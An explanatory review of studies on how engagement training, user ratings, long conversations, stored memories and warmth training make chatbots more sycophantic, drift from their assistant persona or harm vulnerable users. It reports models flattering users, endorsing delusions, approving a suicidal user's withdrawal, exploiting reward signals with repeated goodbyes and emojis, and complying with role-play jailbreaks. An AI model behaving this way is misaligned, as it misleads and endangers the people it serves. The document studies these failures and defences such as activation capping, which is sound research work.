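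OpenAI's later decisions show how hard it is to resist such signals. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and which experts judged safer, but some users found it cold. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The *Journal* later reported that Altman wanted "better use of user signals", which Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took to mean more engagement even if it made the chatbot more sycophantic. According to Fortune (2026), before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it also considered feedback from people who missed that model's warmth as it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

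None of this proves that the newer models flatter people as much. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, for instance, users' past chats did not make GPT 5.1 significantly more agreeable. A company can use feedback about warmth without reproducing the April update if it also measures flattery and accepts some loss of approval.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test at Meta. Users of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. These weights can't be compared directly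 with those in the made-up example, because each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" became more common because people often give a heart when they are ending a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The bot learned to imitate what is said at those moments, which doesn't necessarily earn it more hearts. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who didn't want to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

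Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so even the 28% increase means roughly 1.3 hearts per thousand replies instead of 1.0. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, much more so than the 28% increase. Han and colleagues calculated a range for it from just above zero to about 19%, and they treated every message as independent even though one person may have sent many.

Hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including those where people bonded with the AI. Training on hearts also increased them most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The trained model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. If Meta had released it to everyone, people who used Meta AI for company would have had an outsized influence on its tone, even in conversations with people who only wanted a recipe.

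This is some of the best evidence that emotional conversations supply more of the training signal, which would have to be true for attached users to change a bot through retraining. But many people who put a heart on a kind message are not attached to the bot. Han and colleagues did not identify which users were attached, or test whether the extra hearts went to flattery or bad advice. They found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

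### Chai's engagement training

Two years earlier, Chai Research had trained for engagement on its companion app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) added a small reward model to a chatbot with 6 billion parameters. The chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. As in the BlenderBot 3 experiment by Pang and colleagues, the chatbot's own weights did not change.

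The reward model learned from whether users kept chatting, whether they pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars they gave. The paper reports conversations up to 70% longer, though in most tests the increase was 50% or less. In one test, the researchers followed new users for 30 days.

| Reward model chose replies likely to | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
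|---|---|---|
| Keep the user chatting | +24% | +12% |
| Avoid a request for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
| Do both | +17% | +30% |

The percentages compare each group with users whose app had no reward model. The replies that prolonged conversations the most were not the ones that best brought people back. A company that wants loyal customers therefore has some reason not to maximize the number of messages they send, though people may also return every day to a bot that is bad for them.

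Chai's star ratings were of little use for finding excellent replies, because 84% were four stars, the maximum. Choosing replies likely to get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars, which mainly meant avoiding bad ones, lengthened conversations by about 10%.

Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and did not measure users' wellbeing. They also did not report what kind of replies the reward model favoured, which is a serious gap because the same kind of selection had made BlenderBot 3 less friendly.

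### Meta's social characters

Meta later made engagement the goal of a much larger project. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta launched the characters publicly in July 2024 and released eight more versions of the model by April 2025.

Each version went through the same cycle. Meta collected conversations with the current model, removed those that raised privacy or safety concerns, and selected a varied sample. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained reward models on these choices and used the models to pick good replies. It then trained the next version on those replies and with reinforcement learning, and compared it with the old version in a week-long A/B test on live users.

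The A/B tests measured breadth, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and depth, the average amount of activity among users who engaged at all. The table compares each version with the one in use before it. It also gives the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's, both for conversations with the public and for internal ones with staff and contractors.

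| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

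Meta states that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but its detailed figures show that only six did, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. Only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had gains on both measures that were clearly larger than chance would explain. New features also contributed. Letting the characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, which would account for all of version 9's gain.

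Version 12 had the highest win rate on public chats but reduced the depth of engagement. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored too highly. It then set a limit of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for that limit is thin, since version 14 exceeded it at 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 12's win rate rose on public chats but fell sharply on internal ones, and that gap was probably a better warning sign, though Meta had only one clear failure to learn from.

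### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct training

Meta also trained models to predict whether users would, for example, give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It decided not to use these predictions directly in reinforcement learning because of four biases listed in *CharacterFlywheel*.

First, users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one. They wait for the final answer instead. A bot that learned from their ratings would give long answers when it should ask what the user meant. Second, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the bot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The prediction model then overrates flattering goodbyes, much as the bot trained on hearts overused "bye". Meta compares this to the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

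Third, some kinds of conversation get far more positive ratings than others. Ratings differ between romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a prediction model can score well by identifying the kind of conversation, however good or bad the reply is. Fourth, a user who is already pleased may approve of whatever comes next, so the latest reply gets credit for the earlier ones. This bias could matter a lot with attached users. Someone who loves a character might give a thumbs-up to a careless answer because of months of good conversations, and the prediction model would count that answer as good.

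Meta still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting to help choose training examples. Using the signals this way limits how far a model can exploit them. The goal was still engagement, since Meta kept judging each version by it and its annotators were choosing the more engaging reply.

A bot can also pick up habits from its training conversations without being rewarded for them. Meta's models had been using too many emojis, so in one experiment the company removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The reward model could no longer favour emojis, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to the model imitating emojis in the earlier turns of its training conversations, a habit that training then amplified. A second run with emojis also removed from those turns would have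 tested this directly, but *CharacterFlywheel* does not describe one. Meta did start cleaning up the conversations before training on them.

If affection works like emojis, conversations full of endearments could make a model more affectionate with everyone, even if affection had no effect on the reward model's scores. Meta didn't test this, but it found that an apparently neutral way of choosing training conversations can favour intimate ones. When it chose the conversations with the lowest reward scores, to work on the model's weaknesses, it got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations tended to score low. It switched to choosing conversations in which the scores of several possible replies varied widely.

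### The case for keeping user feedback

Despite these problems, ignoring users would be a mistake. Paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want, which is why Han and colleagues used heart reactions. Users also notice faults that a company never thought to test for. The April update had passed OpenAI's own checks, but public complaints helped the company see the problem within two days.

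Users' corrections can also contain information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had a model insert an error into good answers to difficult questions. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with or without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The comment raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

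In real conversations where a user had complained about a reply, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. These figures are less certain because the software used to judge success agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. More detailed feedback helped more. In the tests with inserted errors, telling the models only that something was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, raised success by 3 to 10 percentage points, while a full explanation raised it by 9 to 32 points.

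Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of chats. They used users' complaints to write better replies and trained a model on those replies. The training helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users often praised a bot for going along with a request it should have refused.

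Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies undervalue feedback because they use AI models to judge the results. In real conversations where only the reply written with the user's complaint had solved the problem, the AI judge preferred that reply 34% of the time when the larger model had written it and 54% when the smaller one had. The judge often missed the correction and favoured improvements in style instead. One result from Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. Their judge preferred replies based on complaints to replies written from scratch in 48% of comparisons when it was shown the complaint, but in only 19% when it wasn't.

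The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues doesn't settle the disagreement, because they gave models feedback to use when rewriting an answer and did not train any model on it. They also left out praise and any complaint that reflected only personal taste. The study is a good argument for using corrections, but not for training on thumbs-ups.

Complaints seem to be more useful than praise. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Chai gained more by avoiding poor replies than by seeking top ratings. A complaint often identifies a particular fault, whereas users may give a thumbs-up because the answer was right, because it flattered them or because they were saying good night. But complaints can also push a bot towards flattery, since people complain about unwelcome truths and justified refusals. For example, users who called GPT-5 cold were complaining, at least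 in part, about a model that had become safer.

A sensible developer would use complaints to find possible faults and use something other than approval to check whether they are real. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would not be enough if the company still released whichever version users liked best, because choosing versions by approval also rewards flattery, though more slowly than training on it. OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April update, and the one that stood out in A/B tests struck the company's tone team as too eager to validate users.

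### What the company reports leave out

*CharacterFlywheel* measures neither attachment nor wellbeing, although it describes the characters as serving entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. Meta tracked safety violations, unnecessary refusals, and whether replies were positive, cooperative or preachy. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. That could mean the characters became kinder, or less willing to tell people anything unpleasant. A character that encouraged a user to drop her friends might score well on every measure of engagement and tone.

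Averages also don't show which users produced the gains. Suppose 5% of users sent 1,000 messages a week and everyone else sent 50. If the heavy users increased to about 1,380 and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 19%, about as much as Meta's best result for depth. The same increase could come from everyone chatting a little more, which would be much less worrying. Meta must be able to tell which happened, but it published only the averages, and not how much people used the characters to begin with. Its tests also lasted only a week, which is too short to see most attachments form or do harm.

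OpenAI has published even fewer numbers. It has not released the A/B results, the weight of the thumbs signal or any breakdown of who gave the ratings, so nobody outside the company can check whether people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally contributed more than their share of the ratings. Both companies could find out from records they already hold by comparing their heaviest users' ratings with everyone else's and retraining a model without those users' ratings. The makers of the best-known companion apps have disclosed even less. *CharacterFlywheel* notes that Character.AI and Replika have attracted many users while their methods remain opaque. Their customers are probably more attached to their bots than most people who chat with a character on Instagram.

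## Experiments on long conversations and stored memories

Training on users' reactions changes a chatbot for everyone, but the current conversation and stored memories can change its behavior for one person without changing its weights. As a model processes its context, it computes many temporary numbers called activations, which reflect things like the subject and tone of the conversation. Different text produces different activations, which lead to a different reply.

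The original ChatGPT could read only about 3,000 words at a time, so the start of a conversation soon stopped affecting its replies. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that some newer models can read more than a million tokens (words or parts of words).

If a companion bot behaves badly with someone who has confided in it for months, the cause could be the length of the conversations, their emotional topics or the stored memories. Experiments can vary these separately, but many change two of them at once.

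### Finding the Assistant Axis

Developers train a language model to play a helpful AI assistant, but the same model can also play other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from the assistant character at any moment. They needed access to the models' activations, so they used three openly available models: Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 32 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

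The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, from lawyers to oracles, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They discarded answers that were out of character and averaged the activations for the rest. This gave each character a long list of numbers, which they treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. They then found the direction in which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was almost at the sober end.

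The researchers computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activations of all the other characters from those of the ordinary assistant. Any reply has a position on the axis, a number that is higher when its activations are more like the assistant's.

Pushing the activations along this axis changed the models' personas. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant and told it to act as an economist, it stopped describing itself as a language model and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing further often produced mystical, poetic speech.

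### Drift in four kinds of conversation

Next, the researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

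The messages that preceded the largest departures from the bot's assistant persona included painful personal disclosures, demands that the bot describe its inner experience, and complaints that it was hiding behind its training. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the bot close to that persona. Emotional conversation can therefore cause persona drift even when nobody is trying to make the bot misbehave.

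In the same study, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the bot's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the bot had moved since its previous reply. This counts against the idea that emotional users gradually wear a bot down.

Suppose a user describes a panic attack. The bot's position will fall sharply if the previous message was about a spreadsheet, but it will hardly change if that message was also about panic, because the position will already be low. The bot ends up in much the same place both times, so the latest message predicts its position but not its movement. If each emotional message pushed the bot a little further from wherever it had been, the latest message should have predicted the movement much better.

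A bot can also return to its assistant persona after drifting away from it. In one conversation, Qwen was told to play a broker of insider information, moved far from that persona, and answered unethical requests every time. Several ordinary how-to questions then brought it back, after which it refused a request about fake passports in half of the attempts.

Earlier messages can still matter indirectly, because users respond to what the bot has already said. As the bot becomes more intimate, users may write more intimate messages, which keep it away from its assistant persona. Fifteen turns is also very short compared with a relationship on a companion app.

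### Drift in long coding sessions

The finding that coding causes hardly any drift may not hold for longer sessions. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with coding assistants, nearly all of them about software. Their main test used a 1,242-turn session. At 12 points they asked an unrelated question in a copy of the context, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

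A model asked about its favourite programming language might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session. Replies were rated from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the trained assistant, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. The difference often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Other people's sessions had a similar effect, so the cause was real working text in general, not one user's history.

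This study measured the tone of replies, not activations, and a fondness for Python is harmless. But its results match Lu and colleagues' finding that drift can appear early, without building up slowly. One short exchange reminding the bot how it should behave restored the assistant's tone in nearly all the models measured.

### From drift to harmful replies

To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues had a model play a character and answer an innocent question, then made a harmful request, such as for help with a ransomware attack. They combined 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model went along with the harmful request, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

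Position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation, which is the square of those figures. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful replies, so leaving it seems to make harm possible but not certain.

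The characters in this experiment came from direct instructions, so the correlation does not measure how much harm emotional conversations cause. Lu and colleagues examine those conversations in case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was cautious at first and described its job as providing assistance, but later told the user it had never interacted with anyone like them. The user stopped wanting to talk to other people and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama approved, described what the user would escape, and did not recognise an emergency. Its position on the axis had fallen slowly throughout the conversation.

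This case shows that a bot can become more intimate and then dangerous as a user grows attached to it, but not that the attachment was the cause. The user was also distressed, isolated and hinting at suicide, and the researchers did not run a comparison conversation with an equally distressed user who was not attached to the bot. The gradual decline is also compatible with the earlier finding about the latest message, since the user's messages were becoming more extreme too.

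### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. While the model writes, software checks the model's position on the Assistant Axis. If the position falls below a chosen minimum, the software raises it to that minimum. Otherwise, it leaves the position unchanged.

The software replaces the activations *h* with *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0), where *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on it and *τ* is the minimum. The researchers set the minimum near the ordinary assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (the successive stages of the model's computation) and 16 of Llama's 80.

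Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, in this case by telling the model to play a harmful character. The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreak results don't show how many lonely users the method would protect. The researchers also chose the settings that worked best on these tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

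They replayed the emotional conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. Llama now treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress and gently suggested contacting other people. A real user would have written different messages after those replies, perhaps accepting the advice or complaining that the bot had turned cold.

All the users in the drift experiments were simulated or played by researchers. The three models were mid-sized and did not reason before answering, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Companies that run companion apps might be unwilling to use capping, because their customers have usually chosen a character that is not much like an assistant.

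### Users with growing delusions

Other researchers have tested how bots respond as a user loses touch with reality. Early tests were short. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each, and Spiral-Bench (2025) simulated 30 conversations with a suggestible user. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points for safety, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. These scores show large differences between models, but not how the models would have behaved in longer conversations.

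Nicholls and colleagues varied the length of the conversation. One of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a simulation, for 116 turns with GPT-5. By the end, the bot had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. In one message, Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication. People scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

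GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-4o denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so users could get dangerous replies from it without a long conversation.

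The same history made two other models safer. With the first 50 turns, GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 1.96 to 2.79. With more evidence that Lee was ill, both models were more likely to question his beliefs and direct him to other people. GPT-5.2 apologised for having gone along with him earlier, although another model had written the earlier replies. Claude's replies became warmer as the history grew, and it used that warmth to urge him to call someone.

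This experiment shows that history can matter a great deal even when the latest message does not change. This qualifies the result from Lu and colleagues, who did not hold the message constant. But Lee's conversation became more delusional as it grew longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. It also used only one invented patient and, in almost every case, a single reply to each message.

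In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed and sleepless user whose suspicions about technology grew into psychotic ideas. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also counted the days on which each model advised the user to spend less time with chatbots or stop using them. The table shows results for eight of the models.

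| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | Days it advised less chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem and offered comfort and information, but they never suggested a break from the chatbot, which could leave an attached user relying on it even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature because the user had described only mild oddities by then. The user's messages were scripted and stayed the same whatever the chatbot replied, so the study cannot show whether good advice would have changed the user's course.

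### Real histories and newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, instead of inventing patients. They gave newer models excerpts of up to 20 messages and had them write the next reply. A judging model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, and it agreed with human annotators about 78% of the time. The table shows how often replies contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, or helped with self-harm or violence.

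| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer or larger models were not better in every way. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, in 27% of replies, against 14% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The original conversations look worst partly because the researchers picked excerpts where the bot behaved badly. They add that the original products may have had memory or instructions that the test lacked, so the test may understate the danger of some real chatbots.

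The researchers then put more of the original conversation before the excerpts, reporting results mainly for GPT-5.4. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A bot might be copying its earlier replies, as Meta's characters copied emojis, so the researchers adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, but did not clearly increase flattery.

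Simple copying therefore does not fully explain the effect of a longer history. Length itself may not be the cause either, since the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations and gave the model more information about the user's beliefs. Adding an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have helped to settle this.

### OpenAI's admission about long chats

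A year earlier, in August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, saying that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages. OpenAI published no failure rates, so its statement shows that the problem occurred but not how often. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion about Bing's Sydney in 2023.

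About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. Extra reasoning may not help much by itself, since Moore and colleagues found no clear improvement when they raised GPT-5.4's reasoning from its default to a high setting. They also read the reasoning of a large Qwen model, which often justified harmful replies as fiction or role-play.

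OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That figure and the results from Moore and colleagues come from different tests, so they do not directly conflict. But OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates for spotting risk that emerges gradually.

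### What memory adds

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that a memory system had more influence on a model than a full conversation did, despite putting much less text into the context. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, started with questions about science, medicine and morals that have accepted answers. For each question, they generated a short conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model the question, giving it either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had saved from it.

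They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the user's belief favoured. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, and 18%, 34% and 41% of the time when given memories from three different systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with memories from the worst of the three systems. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose only from 1.1% to about 3% or 4%, perhaps because firmer knowledge of those subjects makes the model less likely to adopt the user's mistake.

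The worst system, Mem0, saved an average of only 47 tokens (about 35 words) from each moral conversation. The saved text tended to include the user's belief but not the assistant's reasons against it. Making the assistant more critical in the original conversation hardly helped, lowering the rate with Mem0 from 43.7% to 42.1%. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Saving the assistant's side of the conversation also reduced the problem, as did saving a summary instead of separate facts.

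Memory sometimes helped. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memories led the model to the correct answer on most of the moral questions. The software passed on the user's opinion whether it was true or false.

The two-week study by Jain and colleagues used real users' conversations. The researchers tested each student's own chats, a memory profile made from them, and, to control for length, equally long chats that contained nothing about the student. The table shows how each one changed the share of overly agreeable advice, in percentage points, compared with no context.

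| Model | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +15 | +25 | No clear change |

For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, unrelated text raised agreement about as much as the student's own conversations did, so most of the conversations' effect seems to come simply from having a long context. The memory profile was shorter but raised agreement much more. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern, with agreement rising 2 points with the student's conversations and 33 with the profile. Llama's figures are less reliable because long contexts often made it write nonsense and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

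Some of the memory effect may come from the instructions that accompany the notes. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise their answers when they supplied a profile, but not when they supplied the chats. Bensal and colleagues found that the wording that introduced memories could raise sycophancy even when the rest of the context stayed the same. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by changing an instruction, without deleting any stored information about the user.

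Jain and colleagues asked students how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had described their personalities. Accuracy made no clear difference to how agreeable the models' advice was. On politics, however, the models' explanations reflected a student's views more closely when the models had inferred those views correctly. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that personal details in memory changed models' written reasoning on open-ended advice by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, though changed reasoning is not necessarily worse.

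*PersistBench* (2026) lists three kinds of memory that can lead to sycophancy: a user's strong beliefs, self-image and claims of expertise. People who confide in a companion app probably supply plenty of the first two. Suppose a user says that her sister is trying to ruin her life, and the bot suggests a kinder explanation. If the software saves only the accusation, later conversations will start from it without the kinder explanation. These experiments suggest that she could undo much of the damage by telling the bot she had been wrong about her sister, but she would first have to change her mind. The experiments did not compare attached users with others.

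## Experiments on warm bots and emotionally attached users

People who love a companion bot have usually chosen a warm one, so if it behaves badly, the cause could be the warmth its developer trained into it or the way an attached person talks to it. Researchers have varied the bot's warmth in several experiments and the user's emotions in a few. Some of these experiments measured the bot's replies, and others measured its users. Only those that measured replies provide evidence about system susceptibility.

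### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured the bot's behaviour. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion). People who compared the replies agreed that the trained models sounded warmer.

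The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. According to the final version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warm training made all five models less accurate, raising the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine.

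Next, the researchers added a personal remark to each question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the bot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model gently corrected them, and the warm model said they were right. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably describe particular models under the worst conditions, since the averages are mostly lower.

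Happiness, anger and closeness to the bot did not significantly change the gap between the warm and original models. The closeness result is the nearest the study comes to testing attachment, and it suggests that a user's sadness matters more than their fondness for the bot. But adding one friendly sentence to a trivia question is a poor substitute for months of affection. The comparison could also miss an effect of closeness that made both models equally worse.

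### Whether warmth was the cause

Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the extra errors came from retraining in general rather than from warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length.

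The most useful control was cold training, in which the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a concise, emotionally neutral style. Changes in the error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. For Qwen and the larger Llama, the training settings were the same as in warm training, so only the style of the replies differed. GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for cold training, which makes its comparison less exact.

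Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, is another way to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of retraining, because the weights stay the same. This also tended to raise errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than with retraining.

The cold control is good evidence that the style of the training replies matters. But cold replies are also more direct, which may itself improve accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They did not train a model on the unrewritten replies, which would have shown what ordinary retraining does.

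Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that control. They also measured the bot's behaviour, using three models of about 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical questions, three of the four tasks in the original study.

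| Model | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 6 points | 6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 points | 5 points |

Ordinary retraining did about as much damage as warm retraining. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the models were trained on long chats but tested mostly on single factual questions.

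This is convincing for small, heavily retrained models, but it does not overturn the earlier result for larger ones. Ibrahim and colleagues used about a tenth as many conversations, and their cold models lost little or no accuracy, so retraining alone seems to have done little harm there. Shi and colleagues did not retrain any model as large as the ones in that comparison. Their sycophancy test also had little room to show an increase, because all three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before training.

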